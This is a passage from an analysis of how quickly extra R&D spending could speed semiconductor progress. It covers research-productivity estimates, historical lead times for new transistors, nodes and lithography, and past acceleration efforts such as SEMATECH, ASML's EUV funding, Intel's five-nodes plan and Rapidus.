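λ for dollars and λ for people can differ by a factor of almost three, and the method in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* would miss much of the difference in a surge. It divides chip companies' spending by the pay of graduates in the whole economy. Suppose chip companies double their budgets and, as *GATE* assumes, this buys only 27% more research labour because most of the money goes into higher pay. Graduates elsewhere would earn about the same as before, so the measure would show research effort doubling. If the λ for labour is 0.39, progress would speed up by 10%, and an economist who used this measure would report a λ of 0.14.

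The problem shrinks over several decades as the supply of engineers catches up. Its size is uncertain because the 27% figure depends on a factor of 0.35, for which *GATE* allows values from 0.25 to 1.

Estimates based on single companies may not apply to an industry-wide surge, because they measure what happens when one company spends more while its rivals carry on as before. In a surge, the rivals spend more too. They may chase the same improvements, which makes λ lower for the industry than for a company, but they also learn from one another through shared suppliers and engineers who change jobs, which makes it higher. Intel's research alone can't explain its progress, because every new node needed better machines from equipment makers. A company-level estimate also leaves out the gains that Intel's research brought to others. Companies have sometimes pooled research, as in the American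 consortium SEMATECH, and an estimate from years of cooperation may not apply when companies are competing to make the same advances.

Bloom and colleagues point out that ideas from outside the industry, such as a discovery in materials science that leads to a better chip, would raise measured research productivity, so these ideas cannot explain why it fell. But outside ideas could still distort estimates of λ. If outside research grew in step with chip budgets, a statistical model would attribute to those budgets some progress that outside research made possible. A surge confined to chip companies would not produce that part of the progress.

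Chip research effort has grown 6.8% a year. At that rate, it doubles in about 10 years and grows tenfold in 34, so using this history to predict the effect of a tenfold rise in a single year means extrapolating far beyond the record.

### Usable values of λ

For the first few years of a chip-only surge measured in dollars, a λ between 0.1 and 0.4 seems more reasonable than one close to 1. The best direct measurement is 0.39, but it is for tests rather than dollars, and the shortage of engineers should push the value for dollars lower. Over a decade, the value for dollars should move towards the value for people, which could be between 0.2 and 1. These ranges are judgements, because the table has no estimate for a sudden rise in dollar spending on chips.

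| λ | Range | Input | Level | Time span | Source and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Wide variation between studies | Mixed: people and dollars | Mixed, including whole countries | Mixed | Sequeira and Neves; average of published estimates |
| 1.33 | −0.3 to 2.9 | People (spending divided by graduates' pay) | US economy | 1948–2014 | Erdil and colleagues; estimate, not distinguishable from zero |
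| 0.39 | 0.24 to 0.55 | Tests | One software project | About a decade from 2013 | Erdil and colleagues; estimate |
| 1.3 to 2.1 | 0.2 to 11 | People (authors of papers) | Four software fields | 4 to 21 years | Erdil and colleagues; estimates that lean heavily on the starting assumption |
| 1 (0.75 as a check) | None given | People (spending divided by graduates' pay) | Chip industry | 1971–2014 | Bloom and colleagues; assumption |
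| 0.14 | 0.06 to 1 | Dollars | Computer hardware worldwide | No data period | *GATE*; the Stockfish value times an assumed 0.35 |

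## How long past process nodes and chips took to develop

Past projects suggest that a new chip design for an existing node takes about two years to reach buyers, and that a new node takes five to seven. A new kind of transistor or lithography machine (the equipment that prints circuits on wafers) has usually taken more than ten. A surge in spending would therefore improve chip designs first. It would come too late to change most of the hardware going on sale in the next two years, which companies are already developing.

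### From laboratory to factory

Engineers develop a manufacturing process in stages. They start with single transistors in a laboratory to find out whether a new material or shape works. They then move to a pilot line for integration, which combines the new transistor with the hundreds of other steps needed to make a whole chip. The next stage is yield learning, in which they track down defects to raise the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Foundries, which make chips for other companies, then begin risk production, in which customers order wafers before the foundry has finished proving that the process is reliable. In volume production, output grows over several more quarters.

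A thin layer of insulation separates a transistor's gate from the current it turns on and off. By 2003 this layer was only five atoms thick, and electrons leaked through it. Intel replaced the insulation with a "high-k" material, which can be thicker without weakening the gate's control of the current, and replaced the silicon gate with a metal one. *The High-k Solution* (Bohr, Chau and colleagues, 2007), written by Intel engineers, gives an unusually full account of the project.

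Intel's engineers tested at least eight candidate materials, and for the first two years all of them worked poorly because the way the team deposited the layers left gaps that trapped electric charge. The parallel attempts were not independent, since they shared this flaw. When the team switched to building the layer up one sheet of atoms at a time, two families of materials worked much better. But the transistors made from them were slow and hard to switch on, so the team began looking for metals to replace the silicon gate. The engineers discovered each problem only after solving the one before it. A larger budget could have paid for testing more materials and more ways of depositing them, but in the first year nobody at Intel had much reason to look for a metal gate.

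| Stage | What Intel's engineers did | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Searched for materials and made the first working transistors | About 1996 to mid-2003 | About 7 years |
| Integration | Shrank the transistor to 45 nm dimensions and combined it with the other steps, ending with a memory test chip of over a billion transistors | Late 2003 to January 2006 | A little over 2 years |
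| Yield learning and first products | Removed defects, improved reliability and made the first processors | January 2006 to November 2007 | Just under 2 years |

The starting date comes from Physics Today's *Semiconductor industry switches to hafnium-based transistors* (2008), which also reports that IBM and its partners planned to use similar transistors by 2008 or 2009. Bohr and colleagues recall that in late 2004 Intel committed its whole next generation of processors to the new transistor. After that, any extra money, however much, would have had to go into making the chosen design work.

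Yield learning matters more for AI processors than for phone chips because AI processors are larger. If defects fall at random, the share of chips with no defects is e^(−A×D), where A is the chip's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. With 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a 1 cm² phone chip has a yield of 82%, but an 8 cm² AI processor has a yield of only 20%. Halving the number of defects raises these yields to 90% and 45%. Designers reduce the problem by adding spare circuits, so that a chip with a defect or two can still be sold. Even so, a new node can be good enough for phones well before it is good enough for large AI chips.

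Intel had about 22 months between its first complete test chip and the product launch, enough for five to seven full rounds of wafers at today's processing times. More test wafers in each round would have exposed rare defects sooner. Bohr's team also saved time by using simple capacitors for early tests, because they were quick to make, and by trying out the process on memory chips, because Intel had memory designs ready a year or more before its processor designs.

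### Four changes and their dates

High-k metal gate was the quickest of four large changes the industry has made since 2000. The table measures time from two starting points, because the earliest laboratory version of a technology is often very different from the one companies eventually use.

| Change | Earliest work | Working version closer to the final one | First volume production | Years from earliest work | Years from working version |
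|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-k metal gate | About 1996 (Intel's search begins) | 2003 | 2007 (Intel, 45 nm) | 11 | 4 |
| FinFET | 1989 | 1999 | 2012 (Intel, 22 nm) | 23 | 13 |
| Gate-all-around | 1988 | 2004 | 2022 (Samsung, 3 nm) | 34 | 18 |
| EUV lithography | 1986 (first images presented) | 2006 (prototype machines) | 2019 | 33 | 13 |

Intel took 4 years to go from first demonstrating high-k metal gate to producing it in volume. This excludes the search it began in 1996, before it had a working device. The other three took 23, 34 and 33 years from first demonstration to volume.

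A FinFET is a transistor whose current-carrying channel stands up from the silicon like a fin, so the gate can control it from several sides and shut it off more completely. The Northern California chapter of the American Vacuum Society (NCCAVS, 2014) dates the FinFET's predecessor, a Japanese device called DELTA, to 1989. A group at Berkeley won an American defence contract in 1997 to develop transistors for the far future and published a working FinFET in 1999. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Origins of Intel's New Transistor, and Its Future* (2011), Chenming Hu, one of the FinFET's inventors, recalls that Intel invited him to visit within months, but the first FinFET circuits did not appear until 2002 and the first processor until 2012.

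Gate-all-around transistors wrap the gate round the whole channel, usually a stack of thin horizontal sheets. NCCAVS lists laboratory versions from 1988 and 1990 and a stacked version from 2004. In June 2017 IBM, Samsung and GlobalFoundries presented a process for making them for 5 nm chips, according to Elektor's *World record* (2017). Samsung started producing its own version at 3 nm in 2022, five years later. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes most of the world's AI processors, followed at the end of 2025.

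Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light of a much shorter wavelength than earlier machines did, so it can print finer patterns. Research began in Japan and the United States in the 1980s, and Intel approved $200 million for it in 1992, according to *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024). ASML, the Dutch company that is now the only supplier, started its programme in 1997. It shipped prototypes in 2006, a pre-production machine in 2010 and a production machine in 2013. The first phones with EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019, 27 years after Intel approved its funding. The light source was the hardest part, according to *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022). A laser had to hit 50,000 droplets of tin every second, twice each, and for years the light was too weak to print wafers fast enough to be economical. ASML's customers also needed one or two nodes to adjust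 the masks (templates that carry the circuit pattern), light-sensitive chemicals and design software together, because each affects the others.

People working on these projects forecast some dates well and others badly. In November 2003 Intel (2003) gave 2007 as the earliest date for processors with high-k transistors, and it met that date. Hu told chipmakers in 2000 that the FinFET was about ten years from production, and by his own count he was off by one year. Jos Benschop, who led ASML's EUV programme, once expected volume production in 2006, but he says it came 13 years late. The transistor forecasts were probably better because chipmakers could produce the new transistors mostly with equipment they knew, while EUV needed a machine in which almost everything was new. So a forecast for a new transistor that already works in a laboratory deserves more trust than a forecast for a new machine.

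These histories may overstate how long the work has to take. Chipmakers had little reason to hurry with the FinFET while flat transistors still worked. Hu's group designed it for 25 nm when the industry was producing at 250 nm. Cost also caused part of the delay. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030* describes a current case. High-NA machines, the next version of EUV, print finer patterns but cost about $400 million each. In 2022, ASML expected chipmakers to use them in volume in 2025. TSMC found ways to improve its processes without them and now plans to start using them in 2030. If AI profits made finer chips worth more, companies could adopt some expensive technologies years earlier, without any new discovery.

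The histories may also understate the time, because they leave out the technologies that failed. VerWey reports that IBM and NTT, the Japanese telephone company, spent years on a form of X-ray lithography and abandoned it when they could not solve the problems with its masks. A company that doubled its research budget in 1990 might well have spent the extra money on X-rays. The risk of choosing a technology that fails is the best argument for funding several at once, though doing so doesn't make the successful one mature faster.

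### The newest nodes in late 2026

TSMC's plans show which nodes a surge could still influence. The A in newer node names stands for ångström, a tenth of a nanometre, so A14 means 1.4 nm.

| Node | Status or plan | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| N2 | In volume production since the fourth quarter of 2025 | TSMC's first gate-all-around transistors |
| N2P | Volume production due in the second half of 2026 | Improved N2 |
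| A16 | Ready for production in the second half of 2026 | Power wiring on the back of the wafer |
| A14 | Risk production in the second half of 2027, volume in the second half of 2028 | Second generation of gate-all-around transistors |
| A13 | Volume production in 2029 | A14 with about 6% less area |
| A12 | Volume production in 2029 | A14 with power wiring on the back |

Hardwareluxx's *TSMC nennt Details zu A14-Fertigung im Vergleich zu N2P* gives most of these dates. The entries for N2P and A16 come from *台積電先進製程能見度 看到2030年* by 聯合新聞網 (United Daily News). By late November 2026 TSMC had finished a nearly final design kit for A14, the set of rules and models that chip designers work from, according to *TSMC подготовила 1,4-нм техпроцесс A14 к проектированию чипов* (2026). Customers can therefore start designing about two years before volume production. TSMC has already made the main choices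 by this stage, so extra money could still buy test wafers and production lines for A14, but it is too late to change the transistor.

C. C. Wei, TSMC's chairman, said in July 2026 that it now takes five to seven years to develop a node such as A14, build the capacity and reach large-scale production (TechNews, *魏哲家曝先進製程進度！A14 於 2028 年量產，A13 與 A12 接棒 2029 年登場*, 2026). A node started in 2026 would therefore reach large volumes between 2031 and 2033. Wei has an interest in stressing how hard it is to catch up with TSMC, but his range fits Intel's four years from the start of development to launch if we add some earlier research and a longer production ramp.

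Volume production also starts small. TSMC (2026) reported that 2 nm chips brought in 3% of its wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026, half a year after volume production began, while 3 nm chips brought in 30%. TSMC expects to more than double its 2 nm capacity from 2026 to 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積魏哲家：A14客戶參與比2奈米更活躍 將成為比現有N2技術更大的製程節點*. Early wafers are also expensive to make. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), management expected the 2 nm ramp to lower gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the next quarter. Buyers of AI chips therefore get a node's full price-performance benefit a year or more after its official start.

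Each new node also improves chips less than earlier nodes did. Compared with N2, A14 should fit over 20% more logic into the same area, and either run up to 15% faster at the same power or use up to 30% less power at the same speed. N2 and A14 are nearly three years apart, so density improves by about 7% a year, against 41% a year when transistor counts double every two years. If power limits an AI chip and designers use the whole 30% saving for extra computing, performance rises by 43%, or about 14% a year. That is about half the 27.5% annual growth in price-performance that *GATE* starts from, before counting the higher cost of the wafers. For price-performance to keep growing at its old pace, most of the improvement has to come from design, memory and packaging.

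After gate-all-around, imec, the Belgian chip research centre, expects two further steps: the forksheet, which packs neighbouring transistors closer together, and the CFET, which stacks the two types of transistor that every logic circuit needs. Samsung's *From GAA to 3D Stacked FET* describes a laboratory demonstration of stacked transistors that the company presented in June 2026. Samsung first produced gate-all-around chips five years after the 2017 process for making them. If stacked transistors took as long, they would arrive around 2031, and if they took 13 years, as the FinFET did, they would arrive in 2039. A surge in R&D spending could plausibly bring the date closer to 2031, but it would have almost no effect on price-performance within five years.

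### Designing a chip

A chip design that uses an existing process skips most of this. *Defying Moore*, a study in the computing journal *Communications of the ACM*, puts the typical time at advanced nodes at about 18 months from the start of logic design to bring-up, when engineers first switch on and test the finished chip. This excludes the architecture work beforehand and the production ramp afterward.

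| Step | What happens | How far extra money helps |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Engineers decide what the chip should do well and compare options in simulation | Teams can explore many options at once, but they have to guess what AI models will need in a few years |
| Logic design | Engineers describe the circuits in code | Teams can work on separate blocks once they agree how the blocks connect |
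| Verification | Engineers simulate the design to find mistakes | A lot: thousands of simulations can run at once, alongside logic design |
| Physical design | Engineers place and connect the transistors | Partly: teams can divide the chip, but a late change in one block can upset its neighbours |
| Tape-out | The factory receives the design and makes the masks | Little |
| Wafer processing | The factory builds the chip layer by layer | Very little: 14 to 20 weeks, apart from priority in the queue |
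| Packaging | The factory joins the processor to its memory and tests the result | Little for one chip, but more lines prevent queues |
| Debugging | Engineers test the real chip and fix mistakes | Partly: one fault can hide another, and some fixes need new wafers |
| Ramp | Factories increase output | Only if production lines and memory are available |

Wafer processing takes about a fifth to a quarter of the 18 months. Chemistry and machine speed determine how long most of its steps take, since a layer needs a certain time to grow and a furnace needs a certain time to heat the wafer. Even if AI design tools made all the human work instantaneous, the company would still wait 14 to 20 weeks for its first chips, so development could become at most roughly four to six times faster than today, before counting packaging and testing. Designers can still save a lot of time before reaching that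 limit, but each generation requires this wait, and each serious mistake found in testing requires it again.

If the first chips work, the company orders wafers for sale, which take another 14 to 20 weeks. A new design therefore needs at least 21 to 23 months from the start of logic design to its first sales in quantity, plus the time for architecture. A rich company can overlap these steps by ordering production wafers before it finishes testing and throwing them away if it finds a serious fault. It can also hold some wafers before the factory adds the wiring, so that it can fix wiring mistakes without starting again. Both methods cost money but save months, and neither requires new engineers, so they are among the few things that extra money could buy immediately.

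A company with several design teams can also work on successive generations at the same time. This is how some companies have released a new AI chip every year since 2023, although each chip takes longer than a year to develop. More teams make releases more frequent, but they don't make the first chip of a surge arrive sooner. Each chip also improves less on the last when releases are closer together.

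Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI+HW 2035* that AI models evolve over months and hardware over years, so chip designers have to prepare for models that don't exist yet. Some of the extra money in a surge would therefore go into designs that suit outdated models. Shorter design times would also reduce the risk of guessing wrong about future models.

### How much came from design and how much from process

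*Defying Moore* estimates how much process improvements alone contribute by modelling the same chip, at the same size, on different nodes. It divides an AI program's running time into parts that depend on arithmetic, memory bandwidth (how fast data moves to and from memory) and delays in fetching small pieces of data. For large language models, it uses shares of 64%, 26% and 10% respectively.

Moving from 12 nm to 3 nm makes arithmetic 14.5 times as fast, because 6.7 times as many circuits fit on the chip and each of them runs 2.2 times as fast. The parts that depend on delays become about 2.6 times as fast. Memory bandwidth doesn't improve, because the memory sits on separate chips. The new running time is then

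0.26 + 0.64/14.5 + 0.10/2.6 = 0.34

of the old one, so the chip is 2.9 times as fast. The traditional expectation for three node generations is eightfold. From 7 nm to 3 nm the gain is only 1.45-fold. To check the method, the study compared two real Nvidia chips, the V100 and the A100, on six AI programs. Its predictions were too high for five of them and right for the sixth, so it probably doesn't understate what process improvements bring.

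Wafers cost more on newer nodes, which removes most of the gain in price-performance. By the study's figures, a 3 nm wafer costs 2.6 times as much as a 12 nm wafer, so computing per dollar of silicon rises by only about 11% from 12 nm to 3 nm. From 7 nm to 3 nm, it falls by about 6%. Wafers are only part of the cost of an AI chip, and newer nodes also save electricity, which isn't counted in FLOP per dollar. Still, on these numbers, a surge in spending on new nodes alone would do little for price-performance.

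Much of this result comes from the model's assumption that memory stays the same. Tripling the memory bandwidth of the 12 nm chip would make language models run 1.2 times as fast. Combining that bandwidth with the 3 nm chip would make them run 5.9 times as fast, far more than the 3.5 times expected from multiplying the separate gains of 2.9 and 1.2. Each improvement removes the bottleneck that holds back the other. A surge should therefore go to logic, memory and packaging together, and it would achieve less than expected if one of them lagged.

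Design has an even larger share in Nvidia's account. In a 2023 talk Bill Dally, the company's chief scientist, attributed the roughly thousandfold rise in the speed of its single chips over ten years to simpler number formats (a factor of 16), more specialised instructions (12.5), skipping calculations with zeros (2) and the move from 28 nm to 5 nm (2.5). The process change therefore accounts for only 13% of the total on a logarithmic scale. This split overstates design's contribution, because specialised circuits need room, which smaller transistors provided. The figures are also peak speeds per chip, and the chips became much larger and more expensive over the decade. But in both accounts, better transistors explain less than half of the progress.

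Some of the design gains can't happen again. Nvidia got much of its factor of 16 by moving from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit ones, and few bits are left to remove. Google's AI chips, called TPUs, show the same kind of growth. In a January 2026 lecture, *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, Stanford's John Hennessy showed that between the second TPU, from 2017, and the seventh, peak speed on 16-bit numbers rose 50-fold, while memory bandwidth rose only 12-fold. He concluded that the easy gains of specialised chips are largely gone, and that further progress needs new algorithms, new designs and better technology together. A surge in spending would therefore probably achieve less, because design is the part of chip research that can respond fastest.

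### Four lead times

| Type of improvement | Time until buyers benefit | Where extra money saves time | What it can't speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| New design on an existing node | About 2 years, and more for a new architecture | Parallel designs, more simulation, early production wafers | Wafer processing, one round of testing after another |
| New high-bandwidth memory or packaging | About 2 to 4 years | More test lines, earlier orders for equipment | Reliability tests, coordination between several companies |
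| Node already in development | 2 to 3 years for A14, and 5 to 7 for a node that starts now | More test wafers, earlier construction of plants | Choices already made, rounds of yield learning |
| New transistor or lithography machine | Usually more than 10 years, and about 5 at best from an advanced test chip | Several competing options, earlier adoption of expensive machines | Problems that appear only after engineers solve earlier ones |

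The times are approximate, and the one for memory and packaging is the least certain. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips that sits next to the processor in the same package. Memory makers design the stacks, and a foundry or packaging company joins them to the processor, so a new generation needs agreement between several companies but not a new logic node. Packaging can also make better use of an existing node. Hardwareluxx reports that TSMC plans to stack one A14 chip on another from 2029, a year after A14 reaches volume production. Hennessy names cooling, the density of connections, reliability and yield as the obstacles to such stacking. Money can help with these by paying for more test samples, but a reliability test still has to run long enough to wear the part out.

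More equipment would help process research if companies could get it quickly. An EUV machine contains about 100,000 parts from 5,000 suppliers, according to VerWey. When ASML tried in 2022 to raise output from 40 to about 60 machines a year, the main difficulty was that its suppliers could not expand fast enough, according to Hofman. In the first year or two of a surge, research lines and factories would compete for the same machines. A company could give research priority, but it would then make fewer chips to sell.

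A company that starts building a factory only after the process works adds roughly two years of construction to the development time. TSMC avoids this by preparing capacity for A14 now, a year before risk production. If A14 failed or came late, expensive buildings and machines would stand idle. A surge in spending could fund more early construction, which could shorten the last part of the five to seven years, but it would not help a company whose process isn't ready. A new design on an existing node doesn't need early construction because it can use lines that already run, though it is limited by how many wafers those lines can spare.

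## Attempts to speed up chip development with money or cooperation

Governments and chip companies have several times tried to get better chips sooner by spending more or working together. These efforts resemble a surge more closely than the steady budgets behind most statistical estimates, though nobody knows what would have happened without them. On the whole, money helped companies match or regain a pace that others had already set. There is much less evidence that it made the leading company faster.

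### SEMATECH and the cost of duplicated research

Fourteen American chipmakers founded the research consortium SEMATECH in 1987, when Japanese rivals were taking their market. Its budget was about $200 million a year, and the Department of Defense paid just under half. Members contributed 1% of their chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, and lent SEMATECH about 220 of its 400 technical staff. One of its first aims was to shrink the lines on a chip from 800 to 250 nm. SEMATECH tested new machines centrally so that members didn't each have to repeat the tests. In early 1993 it announced that it could make 350 nm lines with American equipment, and volume production at that size followed around 1995.

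In *High-tech R&D subsidies*, Irwin and Klenow (1996) studied how membership in Sematech changed companies' own R&D spending, using data on 71 American companies, six of them members, from 1970 to 1993. After 1988, R&D rose from 10.5% to 11.4% of sales at member companies and from 7.4% to 11.3% at the others. After adjusting for each company's age, its earlier R&D spending, permanent differences between companies and industry-wide ups and downs, they estimated that membership lowered R&D by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points of sales, or about $300 million a year. That was 9% of the sample's R&D.

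There are two hypotheses about what SEMATECH was for. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, members agree to pay for research that each would otherwise leave to its rivals, so total R&D should rise, by up to 1% of sales. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, members stop paying separately for the same work, so R&D should fall while they learn as much as before. Members' R&D fell, which favours sharing. If the sharing hypothesis is right, members saved $300 million and the government spent $100 million, so the same research cost about $200 million less in total. That is roughly 6% of what the companies in the sample would otherwise have spent. SEMATECH covered only part of their research, so this doesn't measure all the duplication in the industry, but the saving is small for the best-known attempt to remove it.

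A fall in spending can also mean less effort. Flamm and Wang point out in *SEMATECH Revisited* that companies which coordinate their research may agree to do less of it if they learn little from one another's work. Members of a joint venture may also contribute too little and rely on the others. But cheaper shared research could make some private projects worth starting, which would raise spending even as duplication fell. Data on spending alone can't distinguish these cases. Data on results might, but Irwin and Klenow's estimates of SEMATECH's effect on its members' productivity growth are imprecise. They range from a loss of 0.4 percentage points a year to a gain of 5.8, with standard errors of about 4 to 5 points.

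The size of the fall is also in doubt. Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data and could not reproduce many of the published results. For one estimate published as −1.04 points, they got −0.01. Twelve of the 71 companies were not directly involved in making chips. When Flamm and Wang added 46 companies and five more years of data, the uncertainty grew. Estimates that gave large companies more weight still showed a fall, but those that counted all companies equally sometimes showed a rise. They concluded that SEMATECH probably reduced members' R&D somewhat, but that this finding does not show why.

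SEMATECH's members found it useful enough to keep paying after the government subsidy ended in 1996, and they paid more than before. Intel believed it had saved $200–300 million through better yields and efficiency, for dues of about $17 million a year. But three members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that SEMATECH had moved from developing processes to funding equipment makers. Spending on projects with equipment makers rose from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991, when the total budget was $233 million. Rivals can share a better machine without revealing how they use it, so cooperation may be easiest in equipment, which makes up a small part of the industry's R&D.

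### The faster nodes of the 1990s

The clearest case of the whole leading edge speeding up came between 1995 and 2001. New nodes had been arriving about every three years, but in this period they arrived every two, a 50% faster rate. Chipmakers reached 350 nm in 1995, 250 nm in 1997, 180 nm in 1999 and 130 nm in 2001. The American industry's 1994 roadmap, a shared forecast of what each node would need and when, had put 250 nm in 1998, 180 nm in 2001 and 130 nm in 2004, so by 2001 the industry was three years ahead of its own plan.

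In 1992, SEMATECH adopted a new long-range plan that made shorter gaps between technologies one of its main goals. Flamm and Wang speculate that its members' investments in acceleration between 1993 and 1997 forced other chip companies to spend heavily to catch up. They point to a jump in R&D as a share of the industry's sales in 1998. But the gaps had already shortened by then, and world chip sales fell by about 8% that year, which would have raised the ratio even if R&D spending had not increased.

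As a rough check, the law of motion implies that making progress 1.5 times as fast takes 1.5 times the research effort if λ is 1, and 2.8 times if λ is 0.4. This is on top of the growth needed to maintain the old pace. At the long-run growth rate of chip research effort, reaching 2.8 times the trend level would have meant fitting about 15 years of normal growth into two or three. The industry's budgets show no sign of a jump that large, so either λ was close to 1 for this kind of work or something other than spending caused most of the speedup.

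Several other causes are plausible. Hundreds of suppliers could see from the roadmap which machines and materials chipmakers would want, and when, so fewer nodes had to wait for one missing machine or material. Companies also began trying to beat the roadmap's dates. The industry had unused technology, including lithography machines with shorter-wavelength light that had been in development since the 1980s. Engineers also learned to print features smaller than the wavelength of the light, which let them use each type of machine for longer. A surge today would benefit much less from these factors, because the industry already plans its nodes years ahead with its suppliers and has fewer proven technologies in reserve.

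Growth in the number of transistors per chip did not speed up much, which is why Bloom and colleagues could treat it as constant. Chips had previously gained transistors partly by getting larger, and when that slowed, faster shrinking of transistors made up for it. Buyers still benefited because smaller transistors cost less, while larger chips cost more. Chip prices fell faster after 1995, although stronger competition explains part of this.

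The two-year interval of the 1990s lasted almost two decades, until about 2014. Intel's next node, which it called 10 nm, arrived in volume in 2019, about three years late. TSMC's latest two nodes, 3 nm and 2 nm, entered volume production three years apart. The number of companies making the most advanced logic chips has fallen from more than 20 at 130 nm to three, as the pace became too expensive for most of the companies that had started it.

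### Paying a supplier to hurry

In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to contribute €1.38 billion over five years to ASML's research and bought 23% of its shares for a further €3.85 billion. The money was meant to speed up the development of EUV lithography and of machines that could handle wafers 450 mm across instead of 300 mm. Intel hoped it would bring both forward by up to two years.

ASML's R&D spending rose from about €0.6 billion in 2012 to about €1.1 billion in 2014, partly because it bought Cymer, its light-source supplier. ASML stopped work on 450 mm machines at the end of 2013 because its customers no longer all wanted them, and the industry still uses 300 mm wafers. EUV reached volume production in 2019, several years later than ASML had expected when it took the money. The funding may well have prevented a longer delay, since the light source was still far too weak in 2012.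 If it saved two years, as Intel hoped, ASML's programme would have taken 24 years to reach volume production without it, instead of 22.

Cooperation had gone better with the previous change of wafer size, to 300 mm. In 1995 SEMATECH invited foreign companies to join a project on the new wafers, and the first factories to use them reached volume production around 2001. Cooperation probably went better then because nearly all large chipmakers wanted 300 mm wafers, while by 2013 only a few companies made enough chips to justify 450 mm.

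### Intel's "five nodes in four years"

In July 2021 Intel was behind TSMC and promised to catch up by completing five nodes in four years. Its R&D spending, which also covers chip design, rose from $13.6 billion in 2020 to a peak of $17.5 billion in 2022. Its capital spending rose from about $14 billion to about $25 billion a year, mostly for factories.

| Node | Plan in July 2021 | What happened | What was new |
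|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 7 | Products in 2021 | On sale from late 2021 | A new name for an improved version of Intel's 10 nm process |
| Intel 4 | Ready in the second half of 2022 | High-volume production in September 2023 | Intel's first use of EUV; the company had earlier called it 7 nm |
| Intel 3 | Ready in the second half of 2023 | Server processors in June 2024 | A refined Intel 4 |
| Intel 20A | Production increasing in 2024 | Intel dropped it in September 2024 before selling any chips | First gate-all-around transistors and power wiring on the back |
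| Intel 18A | Early 2025 | High-volume production in late 2025, laptops in January 2026 | A refined 20A |

Intel counted a node as complete once it was ready for manufacturing, which could be a year before chips reached buyers in large numbers. Counting only nodes that reached products, it delivered four of the five in about four and a half years. One of the four was nearly finished when the plan began, and two others, Intel 4 and Intel 3, belong to the same family. The plan therefore produced two substantially new technologies, the EUV process of Intel 4 and 3 and the new transistors and wiring of 18A. That is about one every two years, the normal pace in the 2000s.

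Intel's later progress was still clearly faster than its move from 14 nm to 10 nm, which took five years. Some of the recovery came from buying the kind of EUV machines that TSMC and Samsung were already using. Some came from paying for an extra, internal process. Intel wanted to introduce new transistors and back-side power wiring together, but feared it would not be able to tell which was causing a fault. The extra process combined the new wiring with the older transistors of Intel 4, so Intel could find the wiring's problems while another team was still working on the transistors. Companies could do more of this in a surge, running some steps in parallel instead of in sequence.

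The spending didn't remove the slow last stage, raising yields. In October 2025 Intel's finance chief said that 18A's yields were high enough to supply products but not to earn normal margins, and that he expected them to reach an industry-standard level only in 2027. Despite its higher budget, Intel dropped 20A to save engineers and money for 18A, and had to buy most of the affected processors from TSMC.

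### Rapidus

The Japanese government and eight large companies set up Rapidus in 2022 to make 2 nm chips in 2027. Japanese companies had not made logic chips beyond about 40 nm, so the plan skipped many generations. Rapidus licensed the process from IBM, which had shown a 2 nm test chip in 2021, and sent engineers to IBM's laboratory in New York State to learn it.

In April 2026, Reuters put Japan's research support for the chipmaker Rapidus at 2.354 trillion yen, about $15 billion, after the industry ministry approved another 631.5 billion yen. According to Argus Media's *Japan adds funding for Rapidus semiconductor project* (2026), the state had also bought shares worth 250 billion yen by June and planned about 300 billion yen more in subsidies for the following fiscal year. Together these make about 2.9 trillion yen. Adnkronos' *Industry Ministry to Invest Additional 150 B. Yen in Rapidus*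 reports that Japan's three largest banks also plan to lend around 2 trillion yen, and that the ministry will guarantee about 80% of it.

Rapidus moved quickly at first. It installed EUV machines and in July 2025, three years after its founding, measured working 2 nm transistors made in its own factory. The next step was SRAM, the fast memory built into almost every processor. Each SRAM cell has six transistors, and chipmakers use large arrays of cells to find defects. According to Bloomberg's sources, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, Rapidus missed a summer 2026 target for working SRAM and was fighting dust in its cleanroom. Rapidus has not confirmed the SRAM problem, and the report doesn't make clear whether single cells fail or only large arrays.

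In April 2023, TSMC's 2 nm process had a yield of over 50% on a 256-megabit SRAM test chip. The yield passed 80% a year later and 90% by May 2025. Volume production began at the end of 2025, about two and a half years after the first result. If Rapidus reached the same yield on such a chip at the end of 2026 and then moved at TSMC's speed, it would start volume production in mid-2029.

On 3 December 2026 Rapidus postponed part of its plan. Some chips will still go into production by March 2028, but others will wait until the year ending March 2029 or later, according to CNA's *Japan's Rapidus delays production start for some cutting-edge chips*. Rapidus said AI had raised its customers' requirements. The delayed chips include high-performance AI chips, which need a revised design kit that customers will get only around 2028, according to UDN's *追趕台積電遇瓶頸 Rapidus高效能AI晶片量產傳延至2028年*. Customers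 could get the standard kit, for car and robot chips, in early 2027. The same article notes that TSMC also starts with less demanding products. Two months before the delay, Khaleej Times' *Japan's $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers* (2026) had described preparations for mass production as on schedule. Outsiders may therefore learn little from a public target about how a process is going until shortly before the date.

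Licensing appears to have let Rapidus skip most of the laboratory stage, which took Intel about seven years with high-k metal gate. It didn't remove the integration stage, because a recipe that works in IBM's laboratory has to work again on different machines in a new building. Rapidus is also trying to process each round of wafers faster. An announcement by Rapidus (2026) lists a state-funded project to develop manufacturing with a short turnaround time, and its factory uses an unusual transport system to move wafers through more quickly. If this works, it would be one of the few uses of money that shorten lead time directly. But the new system also adds a risk, and Tom's Hardware asks whether Rapidus has tested it enough for contamination.

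Despite its funding, Rapidus also had no commitments for large orders in July 2026, only about 60 potential customers, according to *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026). Without large orders it will make few wafers and so learn slowly how to improve its yield. TSMC reached stable 2 nm output for Apple in the summer of 2026, according to ANSA's *Giappone, Rapidus rinvia la produzione di massa dei chip AI al 2028* (2026), so Rapidus is mostly duplicating research that TSMC has finished.

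### China's state programmes

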